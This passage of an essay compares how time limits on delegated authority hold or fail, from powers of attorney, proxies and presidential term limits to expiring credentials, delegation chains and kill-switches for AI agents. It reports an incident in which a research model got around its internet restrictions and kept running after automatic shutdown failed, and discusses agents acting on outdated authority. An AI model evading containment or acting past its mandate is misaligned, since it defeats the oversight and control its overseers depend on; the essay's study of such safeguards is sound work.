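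If the sister emails the buyer on July 1 to say that her brother's authority has ended, and the buyer reads the email, he has no claim against her. An email to a company's head office might not be enough, because under the uniform act a company counts as not knowing about the expiry if the employee who handles the transaction doesn't know.

A dishonest brother might crop the date out of the copy. The sister could then argue that she never gave anyone an undated document, so the buyer's mistake was not her doing. However, the uniform act protects honest buyers even when the signature on an apparently notarized document is forged, so a court might well protect this buyer too.

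A cautious buyer can ask the brother to certify, under penalty of perjury, that his authority is still in force. The buyer can rely on that certification without investigating further, unless he knows it is false. The penalty gives the brother a reason to check the date and makes lying about it riskier.

### When the agent didn't know

Suppose instead that the sister revoked the power on June 20, but her letter was still in the mail when her brother signed a contract on June 25. The revocation had not taken effect, so the contract binds her and he did not exceed his authority. If she had died on June 20 and he had signed without knowing, her estate would have to honor the contract.

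Forgetting the deadline is a poorer excuse, because under the Restatement the agent's belief in his own authority has to be reasonable. An honest misunderstanding is harder to judge. If the document gave him "six months" and he counted from the day it reached him, the test under the Restatement would be whether that reading was reasonable. Under the uniform act, the test is whether he acted in good faith and without actual knowledge that the power had ended. An honest agent might therefore escape liability for acting after the power expired, though he could still be liable for carelessness.

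If a contract the brother signs after his authority expires doesn't bind the sister, she can still approve it, which lawyers call ratification. If she refuses, American common law generally requires the brother to compensate the buyer for claiming authority he didn't have, unless the buyer knew he lacked it.

### Getting the paper back in Germany

German law gives the physical document a larger role. Under the German Civil Code's *Agency and authority* (2021), an agent who presents a written authorization can bind the principal until the principal gets the document back or formally invalidates it. The agent must return it when his authority ends. If he won't, the principal can publish a declaration that it is invalid, which takes effect one month after it last appears in the official newspapers.

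The German rule does not protect a buyer who knew, or ought to have known, that the authority had ended. A buyer who carelessly missed a printed deadline would therefore lose protection, while the American uniform act does not settle this case. German courts have also generally required the agent to present the original, or an official counterpart of a notarized document, so a buyer who saw only a photocopy would probably not be protected.

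If the sister lived in Germany, she would therefore have good reason to ask for the paper back on July 1, because any photocopies her brother kept would be of little use to him. In an American state with the uniform act, recovering the original would not protect her, because a photocopy works almost as well. Even in Germany, a brother who refused to return the document could still use it to deceive an honest buyer until her declaration took effect.

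If the contract doesn't bind the sister, the buyer can ask her under the German Civil Code whether she approves it. If she says nothing for two weeks, the law treats her silence as a refusal, and the buyer can then turn to the brother. Suppose the buyer has spent $2,000 on inspections and has lost a bargain worth $30,000. If the brother knew that his authority had ended, the buyer can claim the $30,000. If the brother didn't know, he owes only the $2,000 the buyer lost by relying on him. The brother owes nothing if the buyer ought to have known that the authority had ended.

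### What is known about abuse

Research on powers of attorney mostly concerns relatives who misuse a valid power to take an older person's money. For *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (2020), Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues collected more than 400 substantiated cases of abuse of people 65 or older from adult protective services in six American counties. In 47 percent of the cases, the abuser had documented or claimed authority to make decisions for the victim. About 85 percent of those abusers held a power of attorney, which comes to roughly 40 percent of all the cases.

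The researchers started from known cases of abuse, so their figures can't show what share of agents abuse their power. If 40 of a county's 10,000 agents appear in its abuse files, the known rate is 0.4 percent, whatever share of the files they make up. Many cases also never reach the files. Vincenti and Steinman (2020), in *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents*, note that family privacy and dependence lead to underreporting and few prosecutions.

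*Preventing Financial Elder Abuse* (Ries, Tsihlis and Somes, 2026) reports that powers of attorney that survive incapacity play a part in an estimated 50 to 85 percent of financial elder abuse cases in Australia. The wide range suggests a rough estimate. Most Australians over 65 report having such a power in place, so it is not surprising that abusers often hold one.

For *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation* (2023), Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues interviewed 31 relatives from 24 families in which exploitation had occurred. The relatives complained of lawyers who had conflicts of interest or seemed incompetent, and of arrangements that were hidden from the rest of the family. The interviews help explain how abuse can happen, but without a comparison group they can't show how much each problem raises the risk.

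None of these studies counts acts that agents performed after their power had expired, and no other figure seems to be available. The abuse figures are a poor substitute because an agent can steal while his power is still valid, and a durable power often has no end date.

The main legal remedies depend on somebody noticing the abuse. Under the uniform act, a spouse, child, caregiver, government agency or person asked to accept the power can ask a court to review the agent's conduct. The court must dismiss the request if the grantor objects, unless she is no longer capable of revoking the power. A dishonest agent must repay what he took, even if the document excuses him from liability.

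But the act does not require agents to send anyone regular accounts. An agent normally has to show his records only when a court orders it or when the grantor, her guardian or another authorized person asks, and he then has 30 days to respond or explain why he needs more time. This protects the grantor's privacy but makes theft harder to detect. Ries and colleagues doubt that making Australia's state laws more uniform would by itself prevent much abuse, because abuse also depends on what people know about these powers and how they use them.

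### Shareholder proxies

A shareholder who can't attend a company's annual meeting can sign a proxy, which authorizes someone else to vote her shares. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act leaves proxies to company law, which sets an end date even if the shareholder doesn't. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, an ordinary proxy lasts 11 months unless the form sets a different term. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allows three years.

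An eleven-month proxy usually covers one annual meeting but not the next. If a shareholder signs a proxy on April 20, 2026, for a meeting in May, it lapses in March 2027, and the holder needs a new one to vote at the May 2027 meeting.

The limit works routinely because the company checks a proxy's date before counting the vote. In a contested election, the other side also has a reason to look for expired proxies. The company can leave out an invalid vote, whereas the sister may not learn about the sale of her house until her brother has signed the contract. Renewal is also easy because large companies send shareholders new proxy forms before each annual meeting.

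## Why did some limits hold and others fail?

Limits mostly held when someone other than the holder could recognize a breach and had the power and a reason to stop it. A company can refuse to count an expired proxy, and Pinochet's fellow commanders could refuse him emergency powers. Nobody in Augustus's Rome was in that position. This doesn't explain why such people exist in some places or why they act.

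A court has authority over both the grantor and the holder of a power of attorney, but nothing comparable stands above a president. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks how constitutions bind powerful people at all, and finds it incomplete to answer, as most do, that "institutions" restrain them. A president strong enough to ignore a term limit may also be strong enough to replace the judges who enforce it, as Bukele's allies did in El Salvador.

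Scholars have proposed several explanations. Each accounts for some of the cases and fits at least one of them badly.

### Shared norms

A strong enough norm needs no enforcer, because the office holder does not want to break it. De Wilde's account of Roman good faith is an explanation of this kind. The American presidency is a better documented example. George Washington left after two terms, and for more than 140 years none of his successors served a third, although no law prevented it. Ginsburg and colleagues think Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson could easily have won a third term.

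Levinson looks mainly for self-interested reasons why people obey a constitution. In a reply, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz argues that they also obey because they feel a moral duty to accept what their community has decided.

It is hard to tell whether American presidents around 1900 kept to two terms out of duty or self-interest, because challenging the custom was risky. In 1896 the Democratic Party declared the two-term custom an unwritten law, probably to keep its own president, Grover Cleveland, from running again. When Theodore Roosevelt sought a third term in 1912, a man shot him as a warning to anyone who wanted more than two. Roosevelt survived but lost the election.

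Franklin Roosevelt doesn't fit this explanation well. He ran for a third term in 1940 at his party's insistence and won, and the two-term limit became part of the Constitution only after his death. His example also had influence abroad. The Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo had cited the American two-term custom when he stepped aside in 1938, and he took the presidency back after Roosevelt broke it.

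A leader can also stay in power out of a belief that it is right to do so. The political scientist James Fearon notes in a 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that almost any faction in a bitter political fight can believe it is right to keep the other side out.

### Divided power and armed force

Devereaux argues that Rome's limit held because a dictator could not govern without magistrates and soldiers, who had no reason to help him stay. Modern evidence from Africa supports the part about soldiers. *Military loyalty and the failure of democratization in Africa* (2017) reports that 82 percent of presidents who could rely on an ethnic army, whose soldiers' fortunes were tied to the regime, tried to defy their term limits, compared with 31 percent of other presidents. Having such an army tripled the chance of success.

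A president who builds an army around his own ethnic group may already intend to stay in office, so the gap does not measure the effect of the army alone. But Senegal's 2012 election provides direct evidence that soldiers' attitudes can matter. According to Texas National Security Review's *The Military and Mass Protests in Africa*, the army had been following the opinion polls and told Abdoulaye Wade, who was running for a third term, that it would not support him if he defied the result, and he conceded.

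The political scientist Adam Przeworski modeled how the balance of force affects whether parties accept elections. Suppose a civil conflict would destroy 30 percent of what there is to govern, and the party with the army's support has an 80 percent chance of winning it. By fighting, that party would gain on average 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of what there was to govern before the conflict. It will accept elections as long as it expects to win at least 56 percent of them. If it expects to win only 40 percent, it does better by fighting, whatever the constitution requires.

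Sulla is the worst fit, because he resigned when nobody could have forced him to.

Modern surveys also seem to support the idea that divided power protects term limits, but their evidence is partly circular. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current leader changed the rules to stay in office or benefited from such a change. More than 85 percent of the presidents trying to prolong their rule govern countries rated "Not Free" by Freedom House, which published the study. A country gets that rating partly because its president has already weakened the courts and the opposition, so the rating cannot show whether the weakening of those checks or the attempt to stay in office came first.

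### A date that everyone can see

Crowds can sometimes stop a president from staying in office when courts and soldiers would have allowed it, but only if enough people turn out at the same time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this coordination as the central problem of limited government. Officials respect a limit when doing so is in their interest, as it is if citizens will resist a breach together. A limit that lasts for this reason is "self-enforcing", meaning that nobody gains by breaking it, given what everyone expects the others to do.

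A ruler can divide the people who might resist him. Suppose a country has two groups, and they can remove the ruler only by acting together. He takes 3 units of wealth from one group and gives 1 to the other. The group that gained has no immediate reason to help the group that lost, unless it expects to be the next victim and will want an ally then. The groups also need to agree beforehand on which acts they will resist, because arguing about it afterward gives the ruler time.

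In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) argues that a calendar of elections helps citizens coordinate protests against a ruler. In his model, a ruler divides the country's resources between the citizens and himself. Any citizen can protest, at some personal sacrifice, but the ruler falls only if enough people do so at once. If each citizen can see only how the ruler has treated him, and small protests go unnoticed, nobody knows whether others are angry enough to join in, and the ruler can keep everything. Citizens can coordinate more easily when an election is canceled because everyone sees it.

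The same reasoning applies to a term limit. Imagine that it takes four of a country's ten main groups, protesting in the same week, to bring down a president. Six have grievances, but one lost its newspaper in March, another lost its farm subsidies in June, and each is afraid to march alone. If the constitution requires the president to leave on January 20 and he is still in the palace on January 21, all ten groups find out on the same morning, and each knows that the others have found out too.

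This may explain why so few modern presidents ignore a term limit outright. A court ruling or referendum allowing a president to stay gives some citizens a reason to believe that no breach has occurred, so fewer join the protest. The same reasoning suggests a weakness in the 60-day limit on American wars. If nobody can agree on when the 60 days began, there is no agreed date on which to object.

But a clear date is not enough. In Fearon's model, it can also happen that nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to. Past successes can change that expectation. *Constitutional End Games*, by Dixon and Landau, describes how Nigeria's Senate blocked President Olusegun Obasanjo's attempt at a third term in 2006. President Muhammadu Buhari later left after two terms, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists Nigeria among 18 African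 countries that actively uphold term limits. Costa Rica and the Philippines followed a similar path after mass protests.

The finding by Versteeg and colleagues that most failed amendments met popular resistance also fits the theory. Burundi is a counterexample. In 2015 people recognized the breach and protested across the country, but security forces killed dozens of them and Nkurunziza stayed in office. In Indonesia, powerful politicians in the ruling coalition did more than crowds to prevent President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term. An agreement among a few dozen insiders may sometimes be enough to uphold a limit.

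The theory is also hard to test, because a president who leaves quietly may have feared a revolt or just wanted to retire.

### Is staying worth the risk?

A simple model can show how a holder might weigh these dangers. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let p be the holder's chance of success, B the value of staying, C the cost of trying and failing, and E the value of leaving on time. The holder stays if

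pB − (1 − p)C > E.

Solving for p gives p > (C + E)/(B + C). With B = 10, C = 20 and E = 2, the threshold is 22/30, so the holder tries to stay only if his chance of success is above about 0.73. If he faces prosecution after leaving, so that E = −5, the threshold falls to 15/30, or 0.5. A president with a 60 percent chance of success would retire in the first case but try to stay in the second.

Armies and crowds affect p, and punishing failed attempts raises C. In this example, though, making retirement more attractive raises the threshold more than making failure more painful does. Adding 4 to E raises it from 0.73 to 0.87, while adding 4 to C raises it only to 0.76. A holder who expects to succeed gives little weight to C, but he gives up E whenever he stays.

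There is evidence that E matters to real presidents. In *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, Baturo followed presidents around the world from 1960 onward and found that whether they tried to stay depended on how much money the office could bring in and on their worries about immunity and status afterward. He also argues, in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, that leaders are readily replaced where they can expect another job after leaving.

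Leaders can also learn from what happened to others. *Costs and benefits of accepting presidential term limits* (Fruhstorfer and Hudson, 2022) lists the fate of earlier presidents among the main explanations in recent research. When British police arrested Pinochet in 1998, eight years after he left the presidency, Fidel Castro reacted angrily. *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) suggests that Castro may have been worried about himself.

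This creates a conflict between justice and peaceful exits. Macky Sall left office in Senegal when his term ended, and the next government accused him of high treason and of hiding $7 billion in debt, according to Global Voices' *Former African presidents on trial* (2025). If the charges are true, Senegal has good reason to pursue them. But a president elsewhere with something to hide may decide that leaving is too dangerous. Prosecuting leaders for overstaying avoids this problem because it raises C without changing E.

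Some prizes and proposals are meant to make leaving office more attractive. In 2007 Joaquim Chissano, who had stepped down as president of Mozambique, won a £2.5 million prize for African leadership. Dixon and Landau would let presidents return after a term out of office, because a permanent ban gives them little to look forward to. A break also gives rivals time to build support. Under their proposal, a departing president could still rule through a successor, as Putin did, so they also want rules against that.

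Franklin Roosevelt fits this explanation badly too. He could expect a safe and honored retirement, and still chose to run again.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Conviction. If success were certain, the formula would have every holder stay whenever B is greater than E. Some people would leave anyway. One could add self-respect to E, but if E can include anything, the model can explain any decision after the fact. Motives are also often mixed. Ukraine's constitutional court had cleared Leonid Kuchma to run for a third term, and he said later that he had never considered it, because he was "a realist" and did not want Ukraine to become a pariah.
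- Mistakes about p. Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble*, studied five democracies that survived an elected leader's attempt to dismantle them. In all five, the leader had overestimated his popular support and underestimated the institutions that could check him. The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to believe in someone surrounded by loyal subordinates. A leader who puts his chances at 0.8 when they are really 0.5 will try to stay, and half the time he will fail.
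- Other people's interests. Dixon and Landau point out that a weak party may depend on its leader to win elections, so its members may push a president to stay when he would rather go.
- Partial attempts. A president can float the idea, watch the reaction and retreat, which costs much less than a failed coup.

### Who has to act, and what renewal costs

Whether a limit held may also depend on what happens by default when it expires, since that determines who benefits if the legislature fails to act. The American assault weapons ban lapsed although most voters wanted to keep it, while national emergencies continue for decades because the president can renew them without anyone else's approval.

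Two cases don't fit the explanation that limits hold when authority expires unless it is renewed. Under the War Powers Resolution, a military operation is supposed to end after 60 days if Congress does nothing, but the US bombing of Libya in 2011 continued past that limit. South Korea's 2024 declaration of martial law had no end date, yet martial law was over in six hours.

A default probably matters most when the holder needs other people to accept his authority. A prosecutor needs a judge to accept an indictment, and a proxy holder needs the company to count the vote. Once the deadline has passed, the judge and the company have a reason to refuse. A president who orders an air strike needs only pilots who assume the order is lawful, and a disputed deadline gives them little reason to think otherwise.

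A related explanation is that a limit holds when renewal is hard for the grantor, because it takes scarce votes or a public fight. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal would deliberately make it harder. Opponents whose votes are needed can also demand concessions. In Argentina, President Carlos Menem needed opposition votes to change the one-term limit, and had to accept new restrictions on presidential power in return.

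But when a constitution is hard to amend, a leader can look for another way around the limit. Burundi required 80 percent of its legislature to approve a constitutional amendment, and Nkurunziza's attempt fell one vote short. The constitutional court then allowed him to run again. Strict amendment rules do not always stop amendments, either. Dixon and Landau cite a study which found that African presidents had amended their term limits 15 times up to 2016. Only five of those amendments went through a procedure about as easy as passing an ordinary law.

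Proxies also fit this explanation badly, because shareholders can renew them very easily, yet the old ones still expire on schedule. Liberia tried another approach in 1943, when it gave a new president eight years but only four for each later term. William Tubman kept winning the shorter terms until he died in office in 1971. Holding elections more often did not end his rule, because he faced no serious opposition in any of them.

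### Why renewal becomes routine

Legislatures that are free to refuse, as Augustus's Senate was not, also renew powers year after year. One reason is that they learn about a power mostly from the people who use it. An intelligence agency knows which of its operations worked and decides what to tell legislators. Most members of Congress knew little about the phone-records program they renewed in 2011. By contrast, when the independent counsel law lapsed in 1999, members knew it from experience, because both parties had faced investigations under it.

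Legislators also risk more blame for ending a power than for renewing it, because the people it harms may never find out, while everyone would know who had voted to end it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a terrorist attack next year, whether or not the police keep a certain power. A legislator who votes to end the power will receive 100 units of blame if an attack follows, so the expected blame is 1 unit. Voting to renew it brings 0.5 units of blame from some civil libertarians. The legislator therefore votes to renew the power, even though it does nothing to prevent an attack.

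After several renewals, refusing becomes even harder to defend. A member who voted yes last year has to explain what has changed.

A war or a house sale eventually ends, but the work of preventing terrorism or restoring normal relations with Iran may never be finished. The holder of the powers can also treat opposite results as reasons to continue. If crime is high, the holder can say the emergency continues, and if it is low, as in El Salvador, that the powers are working. No result then counts as a reason to stop unless the grantor decided on one beforehand.

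Some long runs of renewals are justified, as in Ukraine, but these pressures would lead to further renewals even after the reason for them had ended.

### The main cases compared

| Case | If nobody acts | Who can renew | Who can enforce the limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictators to 202 BC | Disputed; perhaps continued until he resigned | Perhaps the Senate or people | Tribunes and other magistrates | Nearly all left, most of them early |
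| Augustus's provinces | Ended | Senate | Nobody independent | Five renewals; he died in power |
| Germany's Enabling Act, 1933 | Ended | Reichstag, later Hitler himself | Nobody independent | Lasted until 1945 |
| U.S. national emergencies | End after a year | President alone | Congress, if it can override a veto | Roughly fifty in force |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | Ended | Parliament | Parliament and courts | Six extensions, then milder permanent powers |
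| U.S. 60-day limit on wars | Operation must stop | Congress | Congress; courts have stayed out | Exceeded in Kosovo and Libya; disputed over Iran |
| Interim U.S. attorneys | Appointment ends after 120 days | District judges | Courts, when a defendant objects | Judges disqualified several |
| Section 702 surveillance | Law ends, existing orders continue | Congress | Intelligence court | Lapsed in June 2026; surveillance continued |
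| Presidential term limits since 2000 | Term ends | Legislature, voters or courts, by changing the rule | Courts, parties, soldiers, crowds | About a third tried to stay; two-thirds of those succeeded |
| Pinochet, 1988 | Open election after a lost vote | Voters | Fellow commanders | Left the presidency in 1990 |
| Mali's junta | Junta stays | Junta | Neighboring states, through sanctions | Missed both deadlines |
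| Power of attorney with an end date | Ends, though apparent authority may remain | Grantor | Courts; buyers who check | No known count of breaches |
| Shareholder proxies | End | Shareholder | Company, before it counts the vote | Routinely lapse |

In most of these cases, including several of the worst failures, authority was supposed to end automatically, so automatic expiry cannot fully explain why some limits held. The enforcement column matches the outcomes better, but some of that match comes from hindsight. Before the night of the vote, few people could have been sure that Chile's commanders would refuse to back Pinochet.

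The table also underrepresents limits that everyone quietly obeys, because its cases are famous, recent or well documented, and such limits are usually none of these. The cases can show that an explanation is possible, or that it fails in at least one instance, but they cannot establish what caused a limit to hold.

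## How can an AI agent's authority be made to expire?

The most reliable way to make an AI agent's authority expire is to give the agent a digital credential with an end time and have every service check that time before acting on a request. Companies similarly check the date on a shareholder's proxy before counting the vote. The check blocks new requests after the deadline, but it may not stop work the agent has already started.

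### Access tokens

The credential is usually an access token, a piece of data that a service checks before carrying out a request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a user give one service limited access to her account at another without sharing her password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. The token specifies what the calendar may read (its scope) and for how long.

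A token expires at a set time, which a service can check against its own clock, unless someone revokes it earlier. News of a revocation has to reach every service that might accept the token. Suppose a user revokes a one-hour token after 20 minutes. A service that checks for revocations every ten minutes might accept the token for up to ten more minutes, and a service that never checks would accept it for the remaining 40. If the token lasted only five minutes, neither service could accept it for more than five minutes after it was revoked. Short lifetimes also help when the program in charge of an AI agent crashes and can't revoke anything. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses this case.

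OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. Such access lets an AI agent work overnight, but the agent may use its token when nobody is watching.

### Who signs what

An ordinary token doesn't necessarily tell an airline that it is dealing with an AI agent, or whose. South and colleagues propose adding this information in four steps:

1. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites. The provider signs an ID token that describes her.
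2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, or the company that supplies it does so in the background. The AI agent gets its own ID token, which can list its abilities and limitations. Its owner controls the secret keys behind this token.
3. She signs a delegation token, which authorizes the AI agent to act for her. It sets limits and should give an end time or an address where services can check for revocation. It also contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can swap in a different one unnoticed.
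4. The AI agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks them with the provider.

The service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. It can also see when the authority ends, unlike the house buyer who saw a power of attorney with no date on it. But the tokens don't show whether the job is already done or whether the person still wants it done.

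A date limit is also much easier to enforce than a task limit, because tasks are harder to define precisely. An AI model could translate a plain instruction into formal rules for the user to approve, but people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits to resources, such as files, accounts and payment methods, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the AI agent.

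### A $500 budget until 17:00

Suppose the sister who moved abroad wants to fly home. She lets an AI agent spend up to $500 on travel until 17:00. By 16:50 it has chosen a $320 flight, and it asks a second agent to find a hotel with the remaining $180. The first agent orders the flight at 16:58. The airline accepts the order but has not charged her card by 17:00. The first agent has also scheduled a job for 18:00 that will rebook the flight if the fare has dropped.

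| Item | Does it end at 17:00? |
|---|---|
| First AI agent's token | Yes, wherever a service checks the end time |
| Second AI agent's token | Only if it has the same end time or services check where it came from |
| Pending flight order | No, unless the airline checks again before charging the card |
| Copied passport details | No |
| Fare check at 18:00 | No, if the job has its own valid credential |

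If the second AI agent received a new one-hour token at 16:50, that token could work until 17:50. The spending limit can fail in the same way. If the new token repeats the original $500 limit instead of the remaining $180, the two AI agents could spend $820 between them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers tools that track such shared limits and withdrawn grants.

The flight order is harder to stop because the airline checked the token at 16:58 and may not check it again when it charges the card at 17:03. Zhu and Wang show that an order placed by an AI agent can still go through after the user has cancelled the agent's task, revoked its token and seen its program shut down.

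Whether a charge at 17:03 breaks the limit depends on what the sister meant. If she meant that the AI agent could place no orders after 17:00, the airline should complete this one, just as the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 allowed officials to finish pending cases after its end date. If she meant that nobody could charge her card after 17:00, the airline has to check again. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, note that someone can always revoke authority at the very moment an action is under way. They want the rules to settle beforehand whether such actions may finish. (Whether the sister owes the airline money is a separate legal question, close to that of apparent authority.)

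Expiry stops both AI agents from reading her passport details again, but it doesn't delete the copies they have already made or sent to a hotel.

Zhu and Wang propose a way to deal with orders and scheduled jobs that rely on withdrawn authority. The system first withdraws the authority at its source, so nobody can issue new tokens under it. Each outside service then sets up a barrier that rejects anything relying on the old authority, and accounts for what it accepted beforehand. In their tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that withdrew the authority without a barrier. The barrier blocked the action in both runs that included it.

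The tests were small and involved no real outside companies, and the method needs the airline's cooperation. If a service offers no way to check what is pending, Zhu and Wang's system reports that it cannot determine whether the authority has ended. This is better than assuming success after a few minutes of silence, but the sister would still have to call the airline.

### When one AI agent authorizes another

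A company could stop the second AI agent at 17:00 without finding and revoking its token if it stored each grant as a link in a central database, as *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes. When an AI agent asks to open a folder, the system looks for an unbroken chain of links back to a person who is allowed to open that folder. It also checks that the AI agent is working in the right part of the organization.

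In their example, Bob authorizes an AI agent to act for him in the engineering department for one hour. After that, the link expires and the agent loses access. If the sister's grant worked this way, her link to the first agent would expire at 17:00, which would also break the chain to the second. She could also have limited how many times agents could pass the authority on. A limit of zero would have kept the first agent from involving another.

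Ibrahim and Li assume that everyone consults the same trusted system. That is realistic inside a company, but the sister's airline and hotel are separate businesses. Another proposal, *SentinelAgent* (2026), stores the history in the tokens themselves. Each token has an expiry time and a hash of the token before it, and the chain must start with a human. The hash proves where a token came from, but a service still has to compare the expiry times.

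Cutting off an AI agent completely can remove authority it should keep. Suppose the second AI agent also books hotels for the sister's employer. At 17:00 it should lose the sister's authority but keep the employer's. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke one link while preserving any authority the agent receives by another route. Zhu and Wang add that the system must record which grant each job relies on. Otherwise the agent could finish the sister's booking using the employer's permission.

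*Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system for chains of AI agents needs an explicit rule for what happens before anyone revokes authority. If the first agent appears to have been hacked at 16:52, the rule should determine whether the second immediately loses some of its authority. Such a rule is needed because an agent can hold a valid credential without being free to use all the authority it grants at that moment.

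A few early sources favor keeping a record of the whole chain of delegation, narrowing the authority at each step and tying it to a particular task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of these designs, describes this preference as a shared intuition and warns against treating it as a settled consensus.

### Valid when issued, outdated when used

An AI agent can pass every check even after the reason for its authority has gone. If the sister's trip falls through at 16:15, the token remains valid for another 45 minutes. Under American law, a human agent would lose his authority once he should have realized that she no longer wanted the flight, but a token contains no such rule.

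Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, describes this gap between issue and use as the main weakness of current systems. These systems check authority when they issue a credential or start a session, but often not when the AI agent acts. Bucci calls actions that a valid credential still allows after their purpose has ended "ghost execution".

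A credential can also keep being renewed although nobody has reconsidered the job. Software that replaces a ten-minute token for 24 hours renews it 144 times without the user deciding anything, whereas an American president has to sign a notice to continue a national emergency.

Bucci therefore wants standards to track the life of the mandate (the job the user authorized) separately from the life of the credential. The sister's mandate might be to book a flight home, ending when the airline issued a ticket, when she canceled, or at 17:00. If the airline issued the ticket at 16:20, the mandate would end then, even if the token had 40 minutes left. If the token expired at 16:30, before the ticket was issued, the AI agent could get a new one, but only until 17:00.

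Someone still has to decide when the mandate is complete. An airline ticket is good evidence that an agent has finished booking a flight, but it is much harder to tell when an agent has finished "improving" a company's website. If the agent decides this itself, it is in the same position as a president who decides whether hostilities have ended.

Bucci also wants services to check whether the user can still supervise the AI agent. The draft describes five conditions, from normal to permanently incapacitated, which software would infer from signs such as how the user responds. If she became unresponsive, authority would pass to someone she had chosen in advance. This resembles a springing power of attorney, with software in place of the doctor who certifies her condition. A mistake could take control away from a capable person, and the system would have to monitor her constantly. Bucci acknowledges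 that it is still unsettled who should have the authority to make this judgment.

Under both drafts, a service should normally refuse to act if it cannot confirm that the authority is still valid. According to Bucci, most systems carry on instead. If the network failed at 16:55, a refusal could make the sister miss her flight, and stopping a medical device could be dangerous. Bucci allows exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems if designers justify them explicitly.

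### What is in use and what is proposed

Services already use OAuth tokens, which can be limited in scope, set to expire and revoked. Users can also cancel tasks through two newer protocols, the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects AI agents from different companies. But Zhu and Wang point out that neither protocol guarantees that the underlying work has stopped. An existing OAuth extension for passing authority between services records who is acting for whom, but it doesn't determine whether the chain of delegation should continue.

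The delegation token, the central database of grants and the barriers at outside services are research proposals. Ibrahim and Li have used large artificial data sets to measure how much their checks slow a system down.

Standards for mandates are at an early stage, and the foundation's two documents are still drafts. Bucci also discusses AAuth, a draft protocol by Dick Hardt that gives the mandate its own record but does not yet support narrowing authority at each handoff. Two other designs, UCAN and ZCAP, do narrow authority but do not track whether the mandate is over. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on guidance for AI agents. According to Bucci, the guidance covers managing credentials but does not specify when a mandate should end if the credential is still valid.

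### How fast can a developer stop a running model?

A developer can also stop the model itself, whatever its credentials allow. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. The system covers the company's research work, including training and evaluation, and is built to stop the models' output if the system itself fails.

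The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had been able to order a 35-second halt immediately, the model could still have run for almost 19 minutes after the breach.

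Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall what it has already sent. If the sister's AI agent had shut down at 16:59, her flight order would still have been waiting at the airline.

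## Which lessons from human office-holders apply to AI agents?

Lessons about careless grantors apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Lessons about ambitious office-holders apply less well, since an AI agent has no career to protect and can't go to prison. But an agent may still work past a deadline because it hasn't finished the job, and the company that runs it may earn more if it keeps working.

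Several scholars have asked whether the law of agency, which governs anyone acting under a power of attorney, is a good guide to AI agents.

### The case for the comparison

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that anyone who delegates work to an AI agent runs into problems that lawyers and economists already know from human agents. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user will know less than the agent about what it is doing. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may sell or how, so the agent has to interpret its own authority. It may also favor the company that built it over the user, and it may create other AI agents to help.

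The instruction is also vague about time. "A few months" could be a date limit or only a target. The $1 million could be a task limit, or the AI agent might be allowed to keep trading after earning it.

Agency law has rules for some of these problems. A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask what they mean. He can normally appoint a helper only if he reasonably believes the principal agrees, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. Kolt thinks developers could adapt some of these rules for AI agents, but not all.

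Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to identify harms to prevent, but do not want to apply its rules directly to software. They think technical limits can restrict an AI agent more tightly than the law restricts a person. For example, an AI agent can't buy blueberries unless a shop's computer accepts the order, and the shop can demand proof of identity, cap the number of requests, or refuse. Developers can also require software to report what it does, and the software has "little room to disobey."

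Kolt is less confident about oversight, because AI agents may act too fast, and in ways too hard to judge, for people to monitor them. On time limits, Desai and Riedl's argument is stronger when a shop or bank has to accept each action, because it can check whether the agent's authority has expired. Kolt's worry applies more to work such as market research, which an AI agent can continue with fewer outside checks.

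### The case against

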